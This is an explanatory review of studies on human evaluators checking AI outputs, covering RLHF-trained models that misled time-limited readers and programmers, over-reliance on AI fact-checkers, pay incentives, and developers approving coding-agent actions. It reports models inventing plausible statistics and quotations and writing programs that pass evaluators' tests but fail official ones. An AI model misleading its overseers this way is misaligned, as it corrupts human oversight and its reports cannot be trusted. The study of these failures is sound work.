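The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 4,000 words. For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Three to five people had already determined the correct answers by reading without a time limit.

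In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which check the program's output on sample inputs. Each problem had an average of 34 tests. Evaluators had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues screened their evaluators more thoroughly than most employers screen annotators. They hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial in which each person judged ten arguments. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The trials removed readers who agreed with the model blindly and programmers who submitted reasons in ChatGPT's style or wrote careless tests.

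Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At three minutes per verdict, perfect accuracy would earn $60 an hour and guessing would earn $45. Programmers who said they were certain earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who said they were 75% sure earned $4 or $2, and those who said they were unsure earned $2. Someone with no idea would therefore average $5 by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities.

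Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One used a task-specific reward model, fitted to people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. The other used a general reward model, fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs in a pilot. The pilot evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This crude reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

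### More approval, more mistakes

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise.

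With the task-specific reward, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed, so random inattention can't explain the result. The arguments were leading them to the wrong option. They earned about $2.12 per verdict, 13 cents less than they would have earned by flipping a coin.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, including 71% of readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and nine of the ten programmers. The programming result is the least certain statistically (*p* = 0.049) because the group was small.

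### How wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly. It might argue for one option and end up supporting the other, or quote irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments consistently supported one answer, and their logical gaps were harder to notice. It still invented evidence, but this now included plausible statistics and quotations. One evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Sometimes the model quoted real sentences selectively, which could mislead even a reader who looked them up.

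Training changed the programs in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. Evaluators often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model wrote less of it. It also used fewer separate functions and more complicated loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

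### What the time limit contributed

Wen and colleagues set a single time limit for each task, so they couldn't measure the effect of extra time. They did check whether evaluators put less effort into the trained models' work. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Reduced effort therefore doesn't explain the extra mistakes, but evaluators used nearly all of their time and might well have used more if they'd had it.

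*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that used QuALITY passages, did vary the time limit in a pilot. Accuracy was almost the same at 60, 90 and 120 seconds. In the main experiment, which had a 90-second limit, workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate than the rest. But a person can read only about a tenth of such a passage in two minutes. The pilot suggests that an extra minute of skimming helps little, but it didn't test what a person could do with 15 minutes.

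The model's one-sided argument may have hurt Wen and colleagues' readers more than the short time limit did. Parrish and colleagues' workers, who had 90 seconds with the passage and saw no argument, chose the right option 62% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong one. Wen and colleagues' readers had twice as long, but were right 57% to 59% of the time before the model's training and 42% to 52% after it. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, Parrish and colleagues told workers after each question whether they had been right, and Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as rejecting the model's answer.

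A short time limit leaves people open to being misled, but how often they are misled depends on what the model's training rewarded. The strongest evidence for this is in an appendix to Wen and colleagues' paper. They retrained the models, this time rewarding only correct answers, and had people evaluate 160 of the questions under the same conditions. The models became more accurate, and false positives rose much less than before. The reading model's arguments remained unconvincing, since nothing had rewarded it for improving them, and readers tended to answer "unsure".

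Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check quickly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained an OpenAI model to solve school maths problems and gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded only correct final answers, the solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

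Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded the large model for solutions that were both correct and convincing to a much smaller model, which they trained to spot mistakes. They also had the large model produce wrong solutions designed to fool the small one, so that the small model had harder mistakes to learn from. Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the large model's honest solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct, though the model trained only for correctness still solved more problems.

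### A reward model that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, December 2025) reported serious problems in the code behind Wen and colleagues' experiment. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. The model in training received only the start of the passage. The missing text was needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate. In those cases, the model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could raise its score only by sounding right.

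The problem was milder in the programming task. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They supplied the full passage, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the task-specific version, retrain the programming model, or have people evaluate the new answers. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about it in practice.

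Wen's team replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage is a realistic substitute for them. They added that they had never instructed the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded deception, and that developers with limited computing power often cut long texts. Chandna and colleagues object that Wen's team didn't mention these choices in the paper, although they presented the training as standard practice.

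The reply is only partly convincing. A reward model without the passage is like an evaluator with no time to check anything, but the people in the experiment had the passage and three minutes. The problems in the code don't affect their verdicts, which remain good evidence that wrong answers trained to sound right can get past screened, paid evaluators. But these problems do weaken the claim that ordinary training produces such answers, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it was answering questions about.

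### Short, medium and long explanations

When time is fixed, a long answer leaves an evaluator less time for checking, but a very short one may give too little to check. Friedman, Nyanyo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked for the answer length at which people catch the most errors. They paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a standard test of critical thinking. Each answer was 42 to 150 words long and contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the 15, the researchers changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the analysis unchanged.

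| Length of answer | Wrong answers caught (95% interval) | Right answers accepted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 71% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants rejected 29% of the right short answers and 25% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about −0.1, so they couldn't tell right from wrong. For medium answers *d′* was about 1.0, and for long ones about 0.3. Participants' comments suggest they missed so many errors partly because they often found the analysis sound and deferred to the conclusion, even where the two conflicted.

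Friedman and colleagues caution that they didn't separate length from reading time. Longer answers took longer to read, and the researchers didn't record how long people spent or how tired they became. The small number of questions is an even bigger problem. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each length had only two or three, and the medium ones may have contained the most obvious contradictions. To test this, researchers would have to write a short, a medium and a long version of the same wrong answer and show each to different people.

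Length can also persuade people directly. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, every ten extra words in an argument made workers about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, whether that answer was right or wrong.

### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) varied the time much more widely than Parrish and colleagues had. In the study, 393 Prolific workers imagined that they were city councillors and wrote an essay explaining whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the local water. They could draw on seven documents, including a government brochure, a campaign group's pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. Some had 10 minutes and others 30. Within each group, participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third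 of the time, for the last third, throughout, or not at all.

Afterwards, participants rated how relevant and trustworthy each document was and which side it supported. The table shows the average share of ratings that matched the researchers' own.

| Chatbot access | All ratings, 10 min | All ratings, 30 min | Trustworthiness, 10 min | Trustworthiness, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 33% | 43% | 29% | 38% |
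| Throughout | 34% | 40% | 28% | 34% |
| Last third | 38% | 46% | 36% | 39% |
| None | 37% | 45% | 35% | 44% |

Tripling the evaluators' time raised the overall score by about eight percentage points. Scores were still low, given that guessing at random among the three substantive ratings would be right about a third of the time. Part of the improvement may have come from evaluators opening more documents, because Zhi and colleagues counted "I didn't read this" as a wrong answer.

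With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged trustworthiness significantly worse than people without it (34% versus 44%), and about as well as people who had 10 minutes and no chatbot. Zhi and colleagues suggest that the chatbot users relied on it instead of assessing the sources themselves, but advise caution because the differences between groups were small. Chatbot access had no clear effect on the other two ratings.

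The essays show why people under pressure might rely on a chatbot anyway. Zhi and colleagues scored them mainly by counting valid arguments and references to the documents. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored 3.5 to 3.8 points on average, compared with 2.8 for those without it. With 30 minutes, they scored 4.5 to 4.7, compared with 5.8 for those without it, though the 30-minute differences were not statistically significant. Someone who looked only at the 10-minute essays would have concluded that the chatbot helped and missed that its users were no better at judging which sources to trust.

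### Why checking loses to reading

In all these tasks, reading an answer takes much less time than checking it. At 250 words a minute, a 150-word argument takes 36 seconds to read, while a 4,000-word story takes 16 minutes. An evaluator with three minutes who reads the argument first has time to read about 600 words, or 15%, of the story.

A simple calculation shows how this rewards plausibility. Suppose one passage in the story would expose a wrong answer, and that evaluators have a chance *s* of reaching it in time. If they reach it, they reject the answer. Otherwise they approve it with probability *w*, which depends only on how good the argument looks. Then

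false-positive rate = (1 − *s*) × *w*

With *s* at 15%, the 41.0% that Wen and colleagues measured before training with the task-specific reward implies a *w* of 48%, and the 65.1% after training implies 77%. To bring the rate back to 41% against the more convincing arguments, evaluators would have to raise *s* to about 47%, which would take about eight minutes per answer instead of three. The exact figures mean little because real evaluators can search for key words and skip dull paragraphs. But the calculation shows how a more persuasive model can use up extra checking time even when its answers are no more accurate.

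Testing programs works in much the same way. If a faulty program fails 40% of the simple tests an evaluator might write, it has a 22% chance of passing three of them. If training lowers that failure rate to 10%, the chance rises to 73%, and the evaluator would need about 15 tests to catch the program as often as before. A reward based on the two easiest tests encourages this change, and so would preference labels from annotators who stopped after two or three tests.

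Evaluators can check more in the same time if finding the evidence is easier. Parrish and colleagues gave some workers short quotations that people had picked from the story to support each option, and workers could click a quotation to see it in the text. These workers were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than workers who had only the story, and they typically finished in 54 seconds instead of 69. Those quotations were genuine, but Wen and colleagues' trained model made up some of the quotations it gave, so an evaluator would first have to search the passage for the quoted words.

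## Bonuses, practice and AI help for people who check a model's answers

Evaluators who have time to check an answer may still not bother, or may not know where to look. A company can pay them for accuracy, let them practise, or give them an AI tool that finds the evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has results on all three from one fact-checking task.

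### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

The DeepMind researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters had to decide whether each sentence was accurate, and could search the web. Three trained fact-checkers had already rated every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

In the first wave, Prolific workers did the task in paid one-hour sessions, after a tutorial that told them to put quality ahead of quantity. Each sentence received about five ratings. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6% of sentences (84.7% in an appendix). DeepMind's AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to search the web and check claims, was right on 87.7%.

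The AI rater judged each sentence many times, and the researchers used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 sentences out of 1,918. The gain would probably be smaller on new material, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off for how well it worked on these same sentences.

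### Evidence without a verdict

The AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied and then gave a verdict. In a second wave, the researchers tested nine kinds of help by showing different parts of this output to different groups of raters. Another group got no help. The researchers focused on the 280 hard sentences, where raters who copied the AI would do worse than raters who worked alone.

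| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 71% | 61% |
| Search results and quotations | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45%, calculated from the other figures in its row, measures over-reliance, which is how often raters accepted a wrong verdict that they would have rejected on their own. With the fuller help, raters gained 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong, so most of the benefit disappeared. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw only its verdict and a confidence score. When they saw the verdict alone, the drop was too small to be statistically significant.

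Raters who saw only search results and quotations had no verdict to copy, so they had to judge the evidence themselves. They could also trust that the quotations were real, because software had checked that they matched the web pages word for word. An AI that draws the wrong conclusion may still have found the right page, which would explain why this help did no harm on the sentences that the AI got wrong. The overall improvement had a *p*-value of 0.023, but with nine kinds of help tested, there was roughly a one in five chance that at least one would do that well by luck.

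Two other kinds of help had little effect, whether the AI was right or wrong. One was a list of search results without selected quotations. The other was a debate, in which raters saw an AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters may have ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as any other kind of help.

### A bonus worth an hour's pay

The researchers repeated three of these conditions with different raters, who could earn a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right.

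| Help shown | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The unaided comparison best isolates the effect of the bonus, because those groups worked at the same time and differed only in the bonus. The two aided groups with a bonus worked a week after the others. Rahimov and colleagues had combined their bonus with several other changes to the Turing test.

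The bonus may have helped on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong, which people also found harder. Unaided raters judged 67.1% of these correctly with the bonus and 61.4% without it (*p* = 0.049). The overall figures imply that raters with the bonus did about a percentage point worse on the other sentences. The researchers made many comparisons, so a result that barely reaches significance could easily be luck.

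The bonus did not reduce over-reliance. Among raters who could earn it, those who saw the AI's verdict still did far worse on cases the AI got wrong than those who worked alone.

Raters offered a bonus took longer over each sentence, by about the same amount whatever help they had. They may have taken more care, but the bonus rule also rewarded doing fewer ratings. Someone who is right 67% of the time has a 36% chance of winning the bonus after six ratings but only a 19% chance after twelve, because a lucky run is more likely in a short series. Such a rater would therefore do best to spread six ratings over the whole hour.

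A rater who completed six ratings and raised their accuracy from 67% to 75% would have increased their chance of the bonus from 36% to 53%. Raters slowed down but hardly improved, so many of them may have been trying harder without knowing how to do better.

### What practice changed

In a third wave, the researchers opened the task to everyone in their pool, including people who had done it before. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave. That rise of almost seven points is about four times the difference in accuracy between raters with and without a bonus.

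The researchers attribute the rise to practice, some of which raters had gained on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But they did not assign practice at random. Raters who return for a third round may have been good at the task from the start, and weaker raters may have left.

Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference for these better raters. Showing them everything the AI produced, including its confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Skilled raters gain little from quotations they could have found themselves, but they can still accept a wrong verdict from the AI. A company that tests a checking tool on beginners and then keeps it for years could therefore get worse ratings than it would without the tool.

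### Questioning a model that is usually right

DeepMind's raters could look things up, but the evaluators that Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) first studied in *Confirmation bias* could learn about a question only by talking to the model they were checking. The researchers told these evaluators that the model was usually right, but not always.

In this first study, 192 Prolific workers each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each, they made an initial guess, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then gave a final answer, which took about seven minutes in total. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it.

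Half the participants also knew that they could earn a £6 bonus on top of their £18.16. Participants would earn it if an AI that imitated their way of questioning GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions, regardless of whether their own answers were correct. Nobody earned it, though one person's method came within a fraction of a point of that threshold. Everyone was eligible, so the experiment compared people who knew about the bonus with people who didn't. Knowing about it made no significant difference to their accuracy or to how far they followed the model. This is weak evidence about bonuses for careful checking, because participants had no way to tell which questions would help an AI.

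Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. That was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always adopting GPT-3.5's direct answer. Reading arguments for both options did not significantly raise overall accuracy (73% versus 69%), but it did help participants on the questions the model had got wrong.

### Twenty minutes of research

Recchia and colleagues then gave evaluators more time and access to the web. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain through Upwork, and each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each option was to be correct, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, updated their estimates, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes while recording their screens. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Half the freelancers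 also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

After doing this research, people with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Another ten people, who researched without seeing any AI answer, were right 73% of the time.

Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. GPT-4's explanations contained several claims, and confirming any of them may have made people surer of the final answer.

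One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. The task was to choose which of two sentences best translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same words for "At the funeral, I". GPT-4 translated that opening in its explanation and listed the translation as something to check. Someone who checked it would find it correct but learn nothing about which option to choose. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions on these lists were likely to help a non-expert.

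Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, which learned from text on the internet, was wrong on questions where the easiest pages to find are misleading. Those pages would also mislead someone researching the question carefully. Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who had seen the AI's answer with people who hadn't, on only the questions it got wrong. The group without AI was too small for this, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

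The scores of that small group do suggest that seeing the AI's answer made people's scores more alike. Of the ten people who worked without AI, two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 12 percentage points without AI and between 4 and 6 with it. With AI, scores bunched around 74%, as one would expect if people mostly accepted the same answers.

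The researchers recruited the freelancers in two waves with different pay. The first 67 received $17.50 per question whether or not they were right. The other 39 received the same rate plus $15 for each correct answer on 45 of the questions. Average accuracy was 72% to 74% in the first wave and 74% to 75% in the second. The instructions also changed, so the bonus may not explain even this small difference. In both waves, the freelancers' confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose with research.

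The bonus also gave people little reason to disagree with GPT-4. Someone who accepted all of its answers would have earned about $506 in bonuses (75% of 45 × $15), and the average freelancer earned about the same after roughly 16 hours of research.

### Agreeing as a way to save effort

Evaluators who defer to a usually correct model may be lazy or gullible, but they may also have made a sensible decision. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice mathematically. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> be the chance that the AI is right and *P*<sub>H</sub> the chance that the person would be right after working alone. A correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working alone takes effort worth λ. Comparing the expected payoffs shows that accepting the AI's answer is at least as good whenever

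*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of checking feels like losing a penny. The last term is then 1/6, or 17 percentage points. People do best to accept the AI's answer unless they would be right at least 17 points more often than the AI. On DeepMind's hard sentences, an unaided individual's advantage over the AI was only about seven points, so a rater in this position would do best to agree every time.

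Raising the stakes shrinks the last term, but it can't make independent work worthwhile for someone who is less accurate than the AI. The Upwork freelancers were in roughly that position, since people who researched alone were right 73% of the time and GPT-4 was right 75%. The formula leaves out a third option, combining the AI's answer with one's own findings. Evaluators are supposed to do this, and it could in principle be more accurate than either alone.

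People can even appear to achieve this without checking anything. In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who answered incorrectly. They suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, but the strategy would still work. If people know a fifth of the answers and accept the model's on the rest, and the model is right 75% of the time on both groups of questions, they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. They have no advantage over the model alone if it correctly answers every question they know.

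### Why overall accuracy is the wrong measure

An evaluator who always agrees with a model that is right 75% of the time scores 75%. That is higher than the score of people who were really checking, even though the evaluator catches none of the model's errors.

In the first study, GPT-3.5 got one question wrong for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them (37.5%) ended up with the right answer. The participants' overall accuracy of 71% implies that they kept the model's answer on about 82% of the questions it got right. The third row of the table shows a hypothetical evaluator who is better at catching errors.

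| Evaluator | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Accuracy if the model is right 75% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees every time | 0% | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| Participants in the first study | 37.5% | 82% | 71% | 80% |
| Imaginary better checker | 60% | 80% | 75% | 79% |

The imaginary checker catches most of the errors but has the same accuracy as someone who catches none. As the model improves, more of its answers are right, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how rarely the evaluator objects. If the model is right 95% of the time, a company that hired evaluators by accuracy would choose the one who accepts every answer.

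Participants' *d′* was about 0.6, so they could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree. But some of the 72 successes didn't come from good checking. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found 20 in which GPT-3.5 had switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, the participant had noticed contradictions in the model's replies or had pieced the answer together from several of them. That method may fail when a model is consistently wrong.

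Whether such checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The participants corrected 72 wrong answers and abandoned about 103 right ones. They did better than someone who always agreed if a missed error does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed error in a medical answer could easily be that much worse, particularly if a false alarm only means that a second person checks the answer.

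Some researchers avoid the problem by having the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so that an evaluator who always agrees scores only 50%. That makes deference easy to detect, but evaluators outside the lab usually expect the model to be right, and Recchia and colleagues wanted to study the effect of that expectation. Reporting both the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers accepted avoids the problem without changing the task, because always objecting or always agreeing gives a perfect score on only one of the two measures.

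### Paying people to disagree with the AI

If people defer to an AI to save effort, a company could pay them extra for working independently. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 Prolific workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, workers saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept that answer or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen the answer themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had chosen the answer themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

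| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where people usually beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every correct answer | 50.5% | 64.3% | 49.9% |
| Bonus for working independently | 13.0% | 63.2% | 48.2% |
| The same, only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer, but the bonus on every picture did not make them more accurate. Many people chose to answer for themselves and then entered the AI's answer anyway. One wrote that they would do this even if the AI was correct, "in order to receive the bonus". The software could record only which button people pressed, so the company would have paid bonuses to people who were still using the AI's answer.

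The bonus limited to uncertain pictures looks better, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report every difference in the table as statistically significant. With 60 people in each group and effects of the size they report, a standard test strongly supports the drop in acceptance. But chance alone would produce a rise as large as the one from 49.9% to 57.3% about one time in six, and a one-point gain in overall accuracy more than half the time. People in that group also found the task more demanding and finished fewer pictures.

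A penalty for wrong answers can reduce reliance too. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose six questions their AI nearly always got wrong and let participants decline to answer. In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

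In two of these experiments, people could choose whether to see the AI's advice. The stakes reduced how often they asked for it, from an average of 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in one and from 5.3 to 4.5 in the other. Across all three experiments, the stakes raised the share of correct answers among people with AI from 7–11% to 14–17%. People without AI got 27–33% right, so the stakes offset only part of the loss in accuracy.

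DeepMind's bonus had no such effect on over-reliance, perhaps because it depended on a whole session's work. Marcoccia and colleagues attached money to every answer, and in two experiments they reminded people of it at each question. A bonus was also more likely to improve accuracy on the film questions, because the AI was nearly always wrong and any move away from its advice tended to help. A DeepMind rater who became more suspicious would also have rejected some of the AI's correct verdicts. Participants may also have looked up the films elsewhere, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

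Even with money at stake, people with AI rarely said that they didn't know. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes and made asking the AI optional, people with AI declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. Those with AI got 16% right and therefore about 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined all six would have lost nothing.

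## Developers approving the work of coding agents

Paid raters can give a model's answers their full attention, but software developers who use coding agents have to judge an AI's work while doing their own. A coding agent uses a language model to edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. It asks for permission before certain actions. When it finishes, it often submits a pull request, which is a set of changes that someone reviews before they are merged into the main code.

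Both kinds of approval are frequent. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code needs approval before writing any file or running any command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) questioned 447 Microsoft engineers for *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, and 51% of them reviewed code at least once a day. Some developers also run several agents at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually keeps three or four sessions going and checks in when he needs to.

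### How often developers say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude writes before it starts work. Anthropic thinks this difference suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex. That may be right, but rejecting a plan is also an easy way to ask for a different approach, so people probably reject many plans that they don't consider dangerous.

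Many developers avoid permission requests. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered anything run through Python, which amounts to allowing almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Yet experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving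 every step.

The interruptions are only partial evidence that users watch carefully. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause and found that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. New users may object just as often, since someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request instead of interrupting.

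### What a 99% approval rate can hide

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten would do harm.

| Reviewer | Harmless requests approved | Harmful requests approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 990 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 99% |
| Refuses ten harmless requests and no harmful ones | 980 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 990 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

An approval rate doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests. Suppose ten of a coding agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses only those ten and approves 99%. A reviewer who refuses ten harmless requests instead also approves 99%, and one who clicks "approve" every time approves 100%. At the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports, a reviewer would refuse 30 requests, which could include all ten harmful ones or none of them.

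A reviewer that never gets tired can also have a high approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that approves about 99% of the requests it receives from Codex, the company's coding agent. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, so most of the Codex requests it approved were probably harmless.

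Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that how closely people check an agent's action depends on time pressure and trust in the agent, as well as on what the action could do. They advise that software that learns what a user will allow should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

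### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic measured attention more directly in a coding study of 1,053 paid testers, who were not told which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier behind auto mode, an AI model that allows or blocks actions in place of the user, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

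Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving so many requests. Testers who click quickly could also explain part of the drop. They get through more requests, so they would be overrepresented in the later group unless Anthropic chose at random when the dangerous commands appeared.

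The refusals alone also don't show whether testers stopped noticing danger or became more willing to approve everything. Their *d′* fell from about 0.9 to 0.2 if they refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, but it didn't fall if that share dropped from 3% to 0.5% as they tired.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, though developers with a deadline might be no more careful. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because people choose their own mode, and those doing risky work may prefer to approve each step.

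### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

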